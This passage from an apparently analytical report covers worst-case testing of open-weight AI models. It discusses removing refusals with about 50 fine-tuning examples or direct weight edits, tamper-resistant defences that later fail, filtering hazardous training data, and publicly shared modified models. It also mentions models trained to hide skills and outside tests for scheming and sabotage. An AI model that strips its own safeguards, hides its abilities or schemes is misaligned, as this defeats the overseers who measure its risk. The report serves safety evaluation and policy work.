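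Redwood Research suggests testing how well elicitation works on models that researchers have trained to hide a skill. These tests show whether a method can recover performance that researchers have already seen, so they provide no evidence about abilities that nobody has yet elicited. A developer can allow for some error by adding a safety margin to the model's score, but it has to justify the size of that margin.

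### Reasons the score may be too high

Fine-tuning can raise a score without making the model equally useful to an attacker. OpenAI's training material on laboratory mistakes resembled two of its tests, so part of any gain on them could come from familiarity with the type of question. The gains gpt-oss made on those tests were small, so this effect was probably small too, but it could be much larger for a model that responds better to training.

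Choosing the best of several versions also inflates the score. Suppose a team trains five versions of a model, and each would get 50% right on an unlimited supply of questions. On a test of 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the five will score about 56% on average:

50 + 1.16 × 5 ≈ 56

The extra six points are luck, which a final test on held-out questions would remove.

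Testers may also have expertise that attackers lack, as OpenAI's researchers did when they assembled their training material. Wallace and colleagues consider this useful because it helps them estimate an "upper bound" on how much the model could help a novice.

That defence is reasonable as long as everyone treats the score as an upper bound. A bound that is higher than necessary is still correct, but it misleads anyone who reads it as an estimate of what novices will do. It becomes useless when every new model exceeds the warning level, because it then no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. Withholding a useful model because of a very loose bound also harms the people who would have used it.

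Doubts about the second premise are more serious, because skill on a test may not turn into practical help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 57 biology novices working on computer-based problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison.

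But the models often did better alone than novices did with their help. The study included the four SecureBio tests that OpenAI also used for gpt-oss, so a model's own score on tests like these can overstate what a novice can do with its help. Safeguards probably don't explain the difference, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

Physical work may widen the gap further. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the laboratory trial that Musheno cites in the CSIS introduction, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus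 from a known genetic sequence. None involved a dangerous pathogen.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often gave wrong answers when participants needed specific DNA sequences or reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task the researchers could analyse this way.

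So a model can do very well on written biology tests and make little visible difference to novices at the bench. But the trial is weak evidence that the true difference is close to zero. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further on average, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

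Hong and colleagues report that the models' safety classifiers were off, but they don't report removing the safety training. The trial therefore can't show what novices would achieve with a helpful-only model or one fine-tuned for the work. Refusals were probably a small obstacle, though, since the tasks were ordinary laboratory work.

The researchers caution against using the result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Newer models may give better answers, and people may become better at using them. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and these steps would make a real project harder. The result is a good reason to doubt that a high test score means novices can do the work, but it can't set a limit on what they could do with today's models.

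### Reasons the score may be too low

An inflated score still gives an upper bound on misuse, though a loose one. The bound is false when the score is too low, which could happen with gpt-oss if an attacker improved on OpenAI's small training sets and simple tools, or trained the model on the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out.

Some attackers also have more money and expertise than OpenAI assumed, and OpenAI did not ask METR (2025) to consider them. Even a flawless version of OpenAI's test would therefore not measure the risk from a well-funded state.

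Skilled people can also extend what novices can do. In the hypothetical example, the novice couldn't do the specialist fine-tuning that raised the model's score to 60%, but could download the new weights if someone with the necessary skill made and published them. With an open-weight model, a novice can therefore use whatever more capable people are willing to share. A test limited to what a novice can do alone would not measure this.

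A low score for a model working alone is also poor evidence of what an expert could do with it. Zhang and colleagues found that novices using models often did worse than the models did alone. But an experienced attacker might do better than the model alone, by correcting its mistakes and taking over the steps where it is weakest.

New methods can make a sound result out of date even if the model never changes. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that attackers could get more out of the same open-weight model with each later release in a family of frontier models, and it recommends frequent reassessment. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had already warned that a model could gain abilities by using later models as tools.

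For reasons like these, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper ones. They accept that evaluations can assess certain misuse risks if evaluators put in enough effort. These claims are compatible because a test can't show the most a model could ever do for anyone, but it can provide good evidence about what a particular kind of attacker could do with current methods.

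### What changing the weights reveals about other attacks

Testers of hosted models face a similar problem, because they can't try every prompt an attacker might think of. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) borrows an approach from safety engineering. Engineers design a building to bear several times its expected load, and testers could likewise subject a model to a stronger attack than its users can carry out. If changing the weights reveals more capability than any prompt does, the result might also cover prompts that nobody has found yet.

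To test this, the researchers used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in a small Llama 3 model. They had 65 versions in all, including snapshots from different stages of training and one version that another team had published. They attacked these versions in 11 ways, five that used only the model's input and six that changed its weights or internal activity. They then measured how much of the suppressed knowledge came back on a multiple-choice test.

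The most successful suppression method lowered the model's score from 70% to 26%, close to chance. The best input attack raised it only to 28%, but the best attack on the model's internals raised it to 66%. A tester who relied on prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was almost gone.

The researchers also compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best input attack on each of the 65 versions, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 64. AISI then supplied a private input attack that most of the team hadn't seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 versions. The team next attacked nine ready-made Llama 3 models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts.

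This is direct evidence for the first premise, at least where attackers can only send prompts to a model. It also shows how the premise can fail, because on five versions fine-tuning fell short of AISI's attack, and an upper bound should cover attacks unknown to the testers. The evidence is also narrow, since all 65 versions come from one small model and most are snapshots from the same few training runs. On the original model, where nobody had suppressed the knowledge, the best input attack reached 75% and the best attack on the internals reached 71%. Fine-tuning may therefore be a less reliable upper bound when a model has little hidden knowledge to recover.

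The upper bound can also be far above what prompts achieve. In the example above, fine-tuning or a similar attack reached 66% where the best prompt reached 28%, so a developer that based decisions about a hosted model on the higher figure would be extremely cautious. Che and colleagues found that combining the two kinds of attack better predicted the worst result from prompts. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when some of the attacks changed the model's internals. Developers of hosted models therefore have reason to run both kinds of test and report both scores.

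If a model's weights are open, attackers can change them too, and someone with better data or more computing power might do so more effectively than the researchers did. The 66% can therefore serve as a minimum for what these attackers could achieve, although it can still be a cautious estimate for an attacker who can only send prompts.

### Wording the result

A developer should say which attacker its score applies to, because a phrase such as "worst case" doesn't specify the assumptions on which the bound depends. One of METR's urgent requests to OpenAI was to clarify what it assumed about an attacker's computing power, expertise and access to data. The developer should also state the budget, the tools and the number of attempts, and describe the training material in general terms. If it is concerned about both novices and well-funded groups, it should report a score for each.

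The developer should also state how confident it is. *Development and interpretation of evals is complicated*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes strict guarantees, which would have to hold even against future elicitation methods, from predictions, which give a range of likely capabilities. A developer can realistically offer only a prediction. If it expects an attacker to score 60% but sees a 5% chance of a score above 68%, it should compare 68% with its warning level.

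Finally, the result needs a date and an expected lifetime. If the warning level is 70% and the developer expects better methods to add about two points a month to that 68%, the margin would last only about a month. A careful statement might read: "As of October 2026, we think it 95% likely that a group with up to $5 million for computing, specialist data and published methods could score no more than 68% on this test. We have not assessed better-funded groups, and we will repeat the test within a month."

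## How easily further training restores hazardous skills

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, so a low score on a test of hazardous skills is reassuring only if it stays low after further training. Whether the score stays low depends on why the model failed.

When a model gives no useful answer to an openly dangerous question, it may know the answer and refuse to give it. It may have learned the answer in pre-training before the developer trained it to suppress that knowledge, a process called unlearning. Or it may never have learned the answer, because the developer removed the relevant text from its training data. Harmless-looking multiple-choice questions can identify the model that refuses, since it will usually answer them correctly, but the other two may both do no better than guessing.

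A few dozen training examples can be enough to undo a refusal, because they only have to change whether the model answers. Restoring suppressed knowledge takes more work, but often less than its absence from the model's answers suggests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" on top of a model's abilities and rarely alters the abilities themselves. In that case, an attacker only has to disturb the wrapper. If the model never learned the material, the attacker has to obtain it and teach it to the model.

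Suppressed knowledge can be hard to tell apart from missing knowledge, even in principle. Training-data filters miss some documents, and a model that knows plenty of ordinary biology will probably learn the hazardous part faster than one that knows none.

### Measuring how much comes back

A tester can express the result of an attack on a safeguard as a share of what the safeguard had taken away:

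recovered share = (score after further training − safeguarded score) / (score of a comparable model without the safeguard − safeguarded score)

If a safeguarded model scores 30%, and a comparable model without the safeguard scores 70%, further training that raises the first model to 60% closes 30 of the 40 points between them, so the recovered share is 75%. By this measure, the best prompt in the experiment by Che's team recovered about 5% of the suppressed biology knowledge, and the best attack on the model's internals recovered about 91%.

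The comparable model is easy to find in some cases and expensive to produce in others. For a model that refuses, it is a helpful-only version. For a model with suppressed knowledge, it is the same model before the suppression. For a model trained on filtered text, it is a second model trained from scratch on unfiltered text, which a developer that always filters may not have. The tester should also give the comparable model the same further training. That training may add skill that neither model had before, so without this step the recovered share can exceed 100%.

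A single percentage doesn't show how much effort an attacker needed to recover a hazardous skill. As with other fine-tuning results, testers should therefore report a curve that plots the share of the skill recovered against the attacker's effort.

The way effort is measured also matters. In the main attack by O'Brien's team, each run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or about $100 at an illustrative $3 per chip-hour. But the specialist text came from a project whose datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. Plotting restored skill against computing would make the attack look almost effortless, while the result of plotting it against money would depend on whether the attacker could get the text without paying for it.

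A model that knows nothing still gets about 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options, so raw scores can make a safeguarded model look more skilled than it is. A safeguarded model that scores 30% seems to have kept more than two-fifths of the skill of a model that scores 70%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores to account for guessing shows that it has kept 5 points out of 45, or a ninth. The subtraction doesn't change the recovered share.

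Further training can also raise a model's score by teaching it to guess better. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the hazardous-biology test they started from. If a model that scored 25% by guessing at random learned only to choose the longest answer, its score would rise to 46%. Against a reference of 70%, the recovered share would be 47%, even though the model had learned no biology. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

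### The safety gap in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the research group FAR.AI directly measured the safety gap in models that have hazardous knowledge but refuse to share it. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, they multiplied the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology that a model answered correctly by the share of openly dangerous biology requests it complied with. They know of no benchmark that measures both, and publishing one would mean publishing correct answers to questions about weapons.

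Researchers measured Meta's Llama 3 models as released and again after fine-tuning them on about 50 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The last two columns here come from multiplying their rounded figures.

| Llama 3 model, by number of parameters | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Compliance as released | Compliance after fine-tuning | Accuracy × compliance after fine-tuning | Safety gap |
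|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 33% | 32 points |
| 3 billion | 67% | 3% | 70% | 47% | 45 points |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 53% | 53 points |
| 70 billion (version 3.3) | 82% | 18% | 78% | 64% | 49 points |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 68% | 65 points |

Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers removed the safeguards, as Bowen's team had found with Llama 3. Testing only the released versions would have made the largest model look about as safe as the smallest.

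The gap grows with model size, but not steadily. It is smaller at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion because the released 70-billion model already complied with 18% of the requests. An earlier version of that model complied with 39%, and its gap was only about 34 points. A small gap can therefore mean that the safeguards were already weak. The smallest of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models complied with 74% of the dangerous requests as released, and fine-tuning lowered its result. The largest went from 21% compliance to 92%, with a gap of about 60 points.

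The gap also depends on how the tester removes the safeguards, so the figures in the table are best read as minimums. When the researchers edited the 8-billion model's weights directly, without any training, its compliance rose to 98%. This made its gap about 73 points instead of 53, and that 20-point increase is larger than the difference between the gaps of the 8-billion and 405-billion models in the table. Fine-tuning also made answers to harmless trivia questions worse, especially in small models, while the direct edit barely affected them.

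Guessing also inflates these products, since a model that knew no hazardous biology but always complied would score about 25%. After a correction for guessing, the fine-tuned models' products rise from about 25% for the smallest Llama to 64% for the largest, so danger increases with size somewhat faster than it appears to in the table. The knowledge questions were also harmless, so the products are too high if models do worse on dangerous ones.

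These models are from 2024. The closest thing to a repeat on newer ones is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 21 open-weight models, including the Qwen3 family. The researchers attacked each model in nine ways, tried many variations of each attack, and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and plausibility. For every model, at least one attack scored above 0.74 while reducing the model's general ability by no more than a tenth. Early trials on two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3 70B, reached 0.86 and 0.93.

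Without the limit on how much ability a model could lose, the attack that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful also cut its accuracy on a general test from 59% to 18%, and an attacker would have little use for such a model.

*TamperBench* shows that refusals in newer models are still easy to remove, as Anthropic's researchers also found with GLM-5.3. But *TamperBench* measures how readily a model gives harmful answers and doesn't test hazardous knowledge separately, so it can't show whether the safety gap keeps growing as models get larger.

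### Defences that held until someone else tested them

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. One method, TAR, simulates attacks during training so that the model learns to keep its safeguard when someone tries to remove it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024), which introduced TAR, describes it as the first method to withstand the attacks considered in the paper.

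Within months, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues published a critique, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Dombrowski and colleagues cite it as showing that small changes in an attacker's training settings can defeat supposedly tamper-resistant safeguards. According to O'Brien and colleagues, it also found that TAR made models less fluent and damaged unrelated skills.

Tamirisa's team limited their original claim to the attacks they had tried. A model that learns to resist simulated attacks may block only those attacks and still hold the knowledge they were meant to recover, so that a slightly different attack succeeds. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found this pattern across the field. Inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but when other people test them, the best defences last for several hundred.

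Their own results from 2026 are little better. They attacked five versions of a Llama 3 model that other teams had strengthened and released. TAR gave the clearest benefit, lowering the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on a general knowledge test before any attack, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. They also applied seven defences to each of three models, and none resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

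Some of these defences work against a weak attacker. When the researchers limited the attack to a short run with very little harmful material, and tuned one defence to resist it, Qwen3-8B's post-attack score fell from 0.56 to 0.07. The same defence failed against the full attack. Such a defence might be worth having in a hosted fine-tuning service, where the company can limit what customers do, but the developer of an open-weight model can't impose such limits.

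Testing against fine-tuning alone can miss easier attacks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got harmful answers from models with safeguards against harmful fine-tuning, using well-known methods that required no fine-tuning. Success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien's team tried to make models that had never learned the hazardous material. It trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without the documents that might teach hazardous biology. The stricter filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder filter sent suspect documents from the final phase to a classifier that decided whether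 to keep them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on hazardous biology, where they scored no better than chance when they had to answer without comparing the options. The team then fine-tuned them on scientific text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models whose developers had relied on suppressing hazardous knowledge after training.

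This is the strongest published evidence that leaving knowledge out protects a model better than suppressing it later. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, because an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect collecting good training text to be the larger obstacle for an attacker. Their models were also weak, scoring only about 50% on the hazardous-biology test even without filtering. Nobody has publicly shown that the method works as well on a leading model, which might infer the missing facts from the rest of its training data.

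A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions about research papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous subjects, prevented this. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted the widest range of attacks, but every defence failed when the team fine-tuned the models and also supplied the summaries.

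A test of a filtered model should therefore include a version in which the model can search for information, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the information through a search tool could also have found it without the model. That is a fair point about isolated facts, but it is less convincing when the model explains the facts or applies them to a problem the attacker is stuck on.

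Filtering training data appears to work for precise knowledge but not for general behaviour. O'Brien's team also examined another group's models, which had trained on text with toxic and other harmful content removed. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that a model needs no special facts to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request, so there is no small set of documents to remove.

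Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, raised a different objection, telling the Financial Times that filtering could leave models "naive" and unable to recognise when someone is using them for malicious purposes. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found some evidence against this. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. This answers part of the objection by showing that developers can still teach a filtered model to refuse a topic, but noticing bad intentions behind an innocent-looking request is harder.

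### How much retraining a filtered model can withstand

Rathi and Radford also report that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was only about 1/30. These figures measure how much the model failed to learn, not how much computing an attack would need. When the researchers attacked their filtered models with fine-tuning, the models were about ten times as robust as one protected by a leading unlearning method.

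A later experiment makes filtering look much more fragile. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) again used medicine as the stand-in, with models of up to about 1 billion parameters. They counted how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model had to train on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, that is, before the recovered share reached 100%.

| Safeguard in the 1-billion-parameter model | Training needed to match the unfiltered model |
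|---|---|
| Removing whole documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Removing whole documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens |
| Removing individual words and phrases | 0.23 million tokens |
| Removing whole documents, with repeated suppression during pre-training | 2.09 million tokens |

When the subject was suppressed throughout pre-training, recovery took about 20 times as many training tokens as it did after filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in the smallest model, so it may be greater still in larger models. But if a medical paper has about 7,000 tokens, an attacker would need roughly 300 papers instead of 15, which is still a small collection.

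Further training on 0.1 million tokens undid the filtering here, while O'Brien's models resisted 300 million, but the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicts medical text, which partly depends on learning the vocabulary and style of the papers, and that may take very little training. O'Brien's team tested whether a model could answer questions. The unfiltered model in the newer study was also small and not very good at medicine, so a filtered model had less to learn to match it.

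Glarou and Jaggi's own results on medical questions support this explanation. They continued the attack on their two largest models well past the point where text prediction had recovered. The models with repeated suppression still answered worse than those with document filtering alone. But by the end they were no more resistant to the attack than the models with word-level filtering, despite a ninefold advantage on text prediction. A developer could report whichever measure made its safeguard look better, so any requirement to measure recovery should specify a test of answers or practical tasks.

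### Losing safeguards by accident

People also remove safeguards without meaning to. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on 1,000 examples with only safe answers, many of them refusals. Compliance with dangerous biology requests still rose from 0% to 86% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 3% to 77% in the 405-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning the smaller model on harmful examples raised its compliance less, to 73%. With only 50 safe examples, compliance rose to 74% in the smaller model and 60% in the larger one.

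A company that offers hosted fine-tuning and screens customers' data for harmful content would find nothing wrong with such examples. A business could also adapt an open-weight model for its own use and publish the result without knowing that it no longer refused harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that harmless fine-tuning made models more willing to give harmful answers, with little loss of ability.

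Fine-tuning on harmless text also helps testers tell whether a model's hazardous knowledge is suppressed or was never there. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working and the hazardous knowledge returned. The filtered models did no better on hazardous biology than before. The encyclopaedia text had no bearing on the subject, so any facts that came back must already have been in the weights. Testers could run this check without handling hazardous material, though a model that passes might still show hazardous knowledge after training on the hazardous subject itself.

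### Modified models in circulation

Novices can already download many models whose safeguards other people have removed. The creator of one tool for removing safeguards told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 modified models since its release in 2025, and that users had downloaded these models 13 million times. The figures appear in the newspaper's 2026 investigation, which The Irish Times also published as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The tool's creator also claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of the model's release.

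These are the tool-maker's own numbers, and he has an interest in making them look large. Downloads may also outnumber users, since one person may download many models or the same one several times, and many users may only want fiction that the original model would refuse to write. The figures don't measure how capable the modified models are. But the newspaper checked the central claim by removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under 10 minutes on ordinary hardware. In its tests with the safety company Alice, modified models answered questions about biological weapons and malware.

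For a refusal, then, a recovery curve shows only how much effort the first person to remove it needs. Far fewer people could retrain a filtered model and share the result, because they would need specialist text.

Google told the newspaper that the removal of safeguards is a known challenge for all open models and that it rigorously evaluates the safety of its own before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses what its open models can do before releasing them. Neither response makes clear whether the companies test versions with the safeguards removed.

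## Worst-case testing and release decisions for open-weight models

Anyone can remove the refusals from a published model and share the result, so the developer's last chance to act on what that version can do is before publication. This is the main argument for testing open-weight models more strictly than hosted ones. If a company underestimates the danger of a hosted model, it can add a filter, close accounts or withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this to downloaded copies.

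Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models.

If a developer regrets a release, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests stopping further downloads to slow the model's spread and releasing a safer replacement so that the harmful model falls out of use sooner. These steps would probably protect ordinary users more than they would hinder attackers, who have no reason to delete a dangerous copy or prefer a safer one.

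Service-level safeguards also don't apply to copies of the model that others run from the published weights. Some developers release a content filter with the weights. The filter can prevent accidents and hinder unsophisticated users, but anyone can switch it off.

Once someone has removed an open-weight model's refusals and shared the modified copy, other attackers can download it, whereas on a hosted service every attacker has to get past the company's defences. A test of an open-weight model therefore has to represent the most capable people who might share their work, not just the typical user.

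The largest models are a partial exception, because few people own the hardware to run them. Inkling, an open-weight model that the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, has 975 billion parameters. Even when compressed, it needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to the company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from modified frontier models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But people can rent the hardware or pay other companies that host Inkling, so the barrier is lower than the price of the machines suggests.

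### What open weights offer defenders and researchers

Open weights also help people who are trying to prevent harm. A security team can adapt a model and run it on its own computers to look for flaws or respond to an attack, without depending on a hosted service that might refuse the request. Researchers who study how models work internally often need the weights. Many public experiments on removing and restoring safeguards used Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and outsiders could not have done them on a closed model.

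Tse and colleagues list other benefits that have little to do with safety. Organisations can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and people can adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) adds that without strong open models, expertise in training and deploying AI could become concentrated in a few laboratories.

Whether defenders gain more than attackers is uncertain. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic says found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. Defenders could use such a model to find and fix flaws before anyone exploited them, but attackers could exploit flaws in the many systems that nobody had patched yet. The balance may also differ between fields, since a company can sometimes fix a software flaw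 within days, but a new vaccine takes months at best.

These benefits matter when a developer decides how to respond to a worrying result, but they are a poor reason to skip the test, because weighing them against the risks of release requires an estimate of those risks. Some of the benefits can also be achieved even if testing delays the release. Vetted defenders could use a hosted copy while testing continues, although researchers who need the weights would have to wait or get supervised access.

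### Absolute and marginal risk

Once a developer knows what its model can do in the worst case, it needs a way to judge the result, such as absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the harm people could do with the model, judged against a fixed standard regardless of what else is available. Marginal risk is only the harm the release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools.

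OpenAI's High threshold in biology is close to an absolute standard because its baseline is fixed at 2021. A developer that compares its model with the open-weight models already available is measuring marginal risk, and its baseline rises whenever someone publishes a stronger one.

Marginal risk is a sensible guide to a single release decision. If attackers can already get the same help easily elsewhere, withholding a model deprives people of a useful tool and protects almost nobody. But several releases that each add little risk can add a lot together.

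Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 45% on a test of hazardous skills, and experts consider it unsafe to publish the weights of any model scoring above 60%. Four developers then release models in turn. Each applies a marginal test, publishing if its model scores no more than 4 points above the strongest open-weight model at the time.

| Release | Score | Increase over the previous best | Passes the marginal test? | Total increase since the start | Within the absolute limit? |
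|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 4 points | Yes | 4 points | Yes |
| B | 53% | 4 points | Yes | 8 points | Yes |
| C | 57% | 4 points | Yes | 12 points | Yes |
| D | 61% | 4 points | Yes | 16 points | No |

After *n* releases, the marginal test permits a score as high as:

45 + 4*n*

The developer of model D can truthfully say it added only 4 points. Nobody had to justify the total increase of 16 points, and a fifth developer could now publish another model at 61% and report no increase.

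The releases can come from different companies. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the risks of Chinese AI to US national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers of capable open-weight models. The baseline can also change quickly. The day after Inkling came out, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it led a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). A developer releasing a coding model that weekend would have had a stronger open-weight model for comparison than Thinking Machines Lab had a few days earlier.

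Measurement error can hide larger steps. If two models each answer a different set of 100 questions and score near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 5 points. The margin of error for the difference between them, at the usual 95% confidence level, is then:

1.96 × √(5² + 5²) ≈ 14 points

A developer could report no significant increase over the strongest open model even if the true increase were 8 or 10 points. Testing both models on the same, larger set of questions would narrow the margin of error.

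Both models also need the same elicitation. A developer that removed refusals from its competitors' models but not from its own would make its own model look safer than it was. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with Chinese models erred in the opposite direction, toward caution.

Closed models can be a misleading baseline because their safeguards limit who can use their capabilities. An open-weight model that matches a closed one may still give attackers much more than they can get now. The relevant comparison is with what attackers can extract from the hosted service in practice, which is usually less than a helpful-only version of the same model would provide.

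A developer can curb the upward drift by comparing its model with the best open-weight model on a fixed date, or by adding an absolute limit. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether to change the release threshold in light of the cumulative trend. But an absolute limit helps less once another developer has released a model that exceeds it, because withholding an equally capable model doesn't take the first one out of circulation. Worst-case testing therefore matters most for a model that would become the strongest open-weight model in a hazardous field.

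### How Thinking Machines Lab tested Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open-weight model, on 15 July 2026, and also published a smaller version, Inkling-Small. The company said neither was among the most capable models, so it mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models.

Besides Inkling's skill, the company considered whether the model's ability to accept images and sound as well as text, or the ease of accessing and customising it, might make harmful skills easier to use. This is a better test of marginal risk than comparing scores, because a model that is no more skilled than its predecessors can still add risk by being more convenient.

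Thinking Machines Lab's internal evaluations covered the models' knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. The evaluations also included other harmful requests, some in tasks where the models used tools, and harmful prompts paired with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages. The company reports that Inkling's results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

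Four outside organisations also got early access. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules on acceptable behaviour, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. Only FAR.AI tested for skills in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a model stripped of its safeguards differs most from the released one.

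The third part was a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities. The company used what the Inkling card calls "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate what the model could do in weapons and cyber tasks without its safeguards. It concluded that Inkling did not offer materially more help than existing open-weight models.

The card gives no scores or refusal rates for these variants. It also doesn't specify whether the company trained them on hazardous tasks, so readers can't tell from the card whether the study was closer to a helpful-only test or to OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss.

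The safety scores in the card are for the released model. On FORTRESS, a benchmark that includes adversarial prompts meant to elicit harmful help, Inkling scored 78%, the highest of six open-weight models, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lowest at 36%. These scores are useful to a business choosing a model for its customers, but they don't measure what someone could do with Inkling after removing its refusals.

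The general scores give the company's conclusion some indirect support. Inkling did worse than GLM-5.2 on all seven of the card's reasoning and coding tests. The widest gap was on Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work, where Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM-5.2 82.7%. But a model can be weaker overall and still stronger in one hazardous area, so the missing scores matter.

The company's conclusion also covers only marginal risk. AISI's tests put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. Inkling could therefore be fairly dangerous in absolute terms without adding much to what attackers could already download.

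### DeepSeek's three tiers

The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses both marginal and absolute comparisons in a policy it published on 3 December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company classifies each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The conditions below combine 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), written for the business news outlet Yicai, with IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

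| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | DeepSeek analyses it against the company's red lines, applies strict safeguards, considers a staged release, and gets approval from an internal committee |
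| L3 | At or above the frontier | DeepSeek also documents a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

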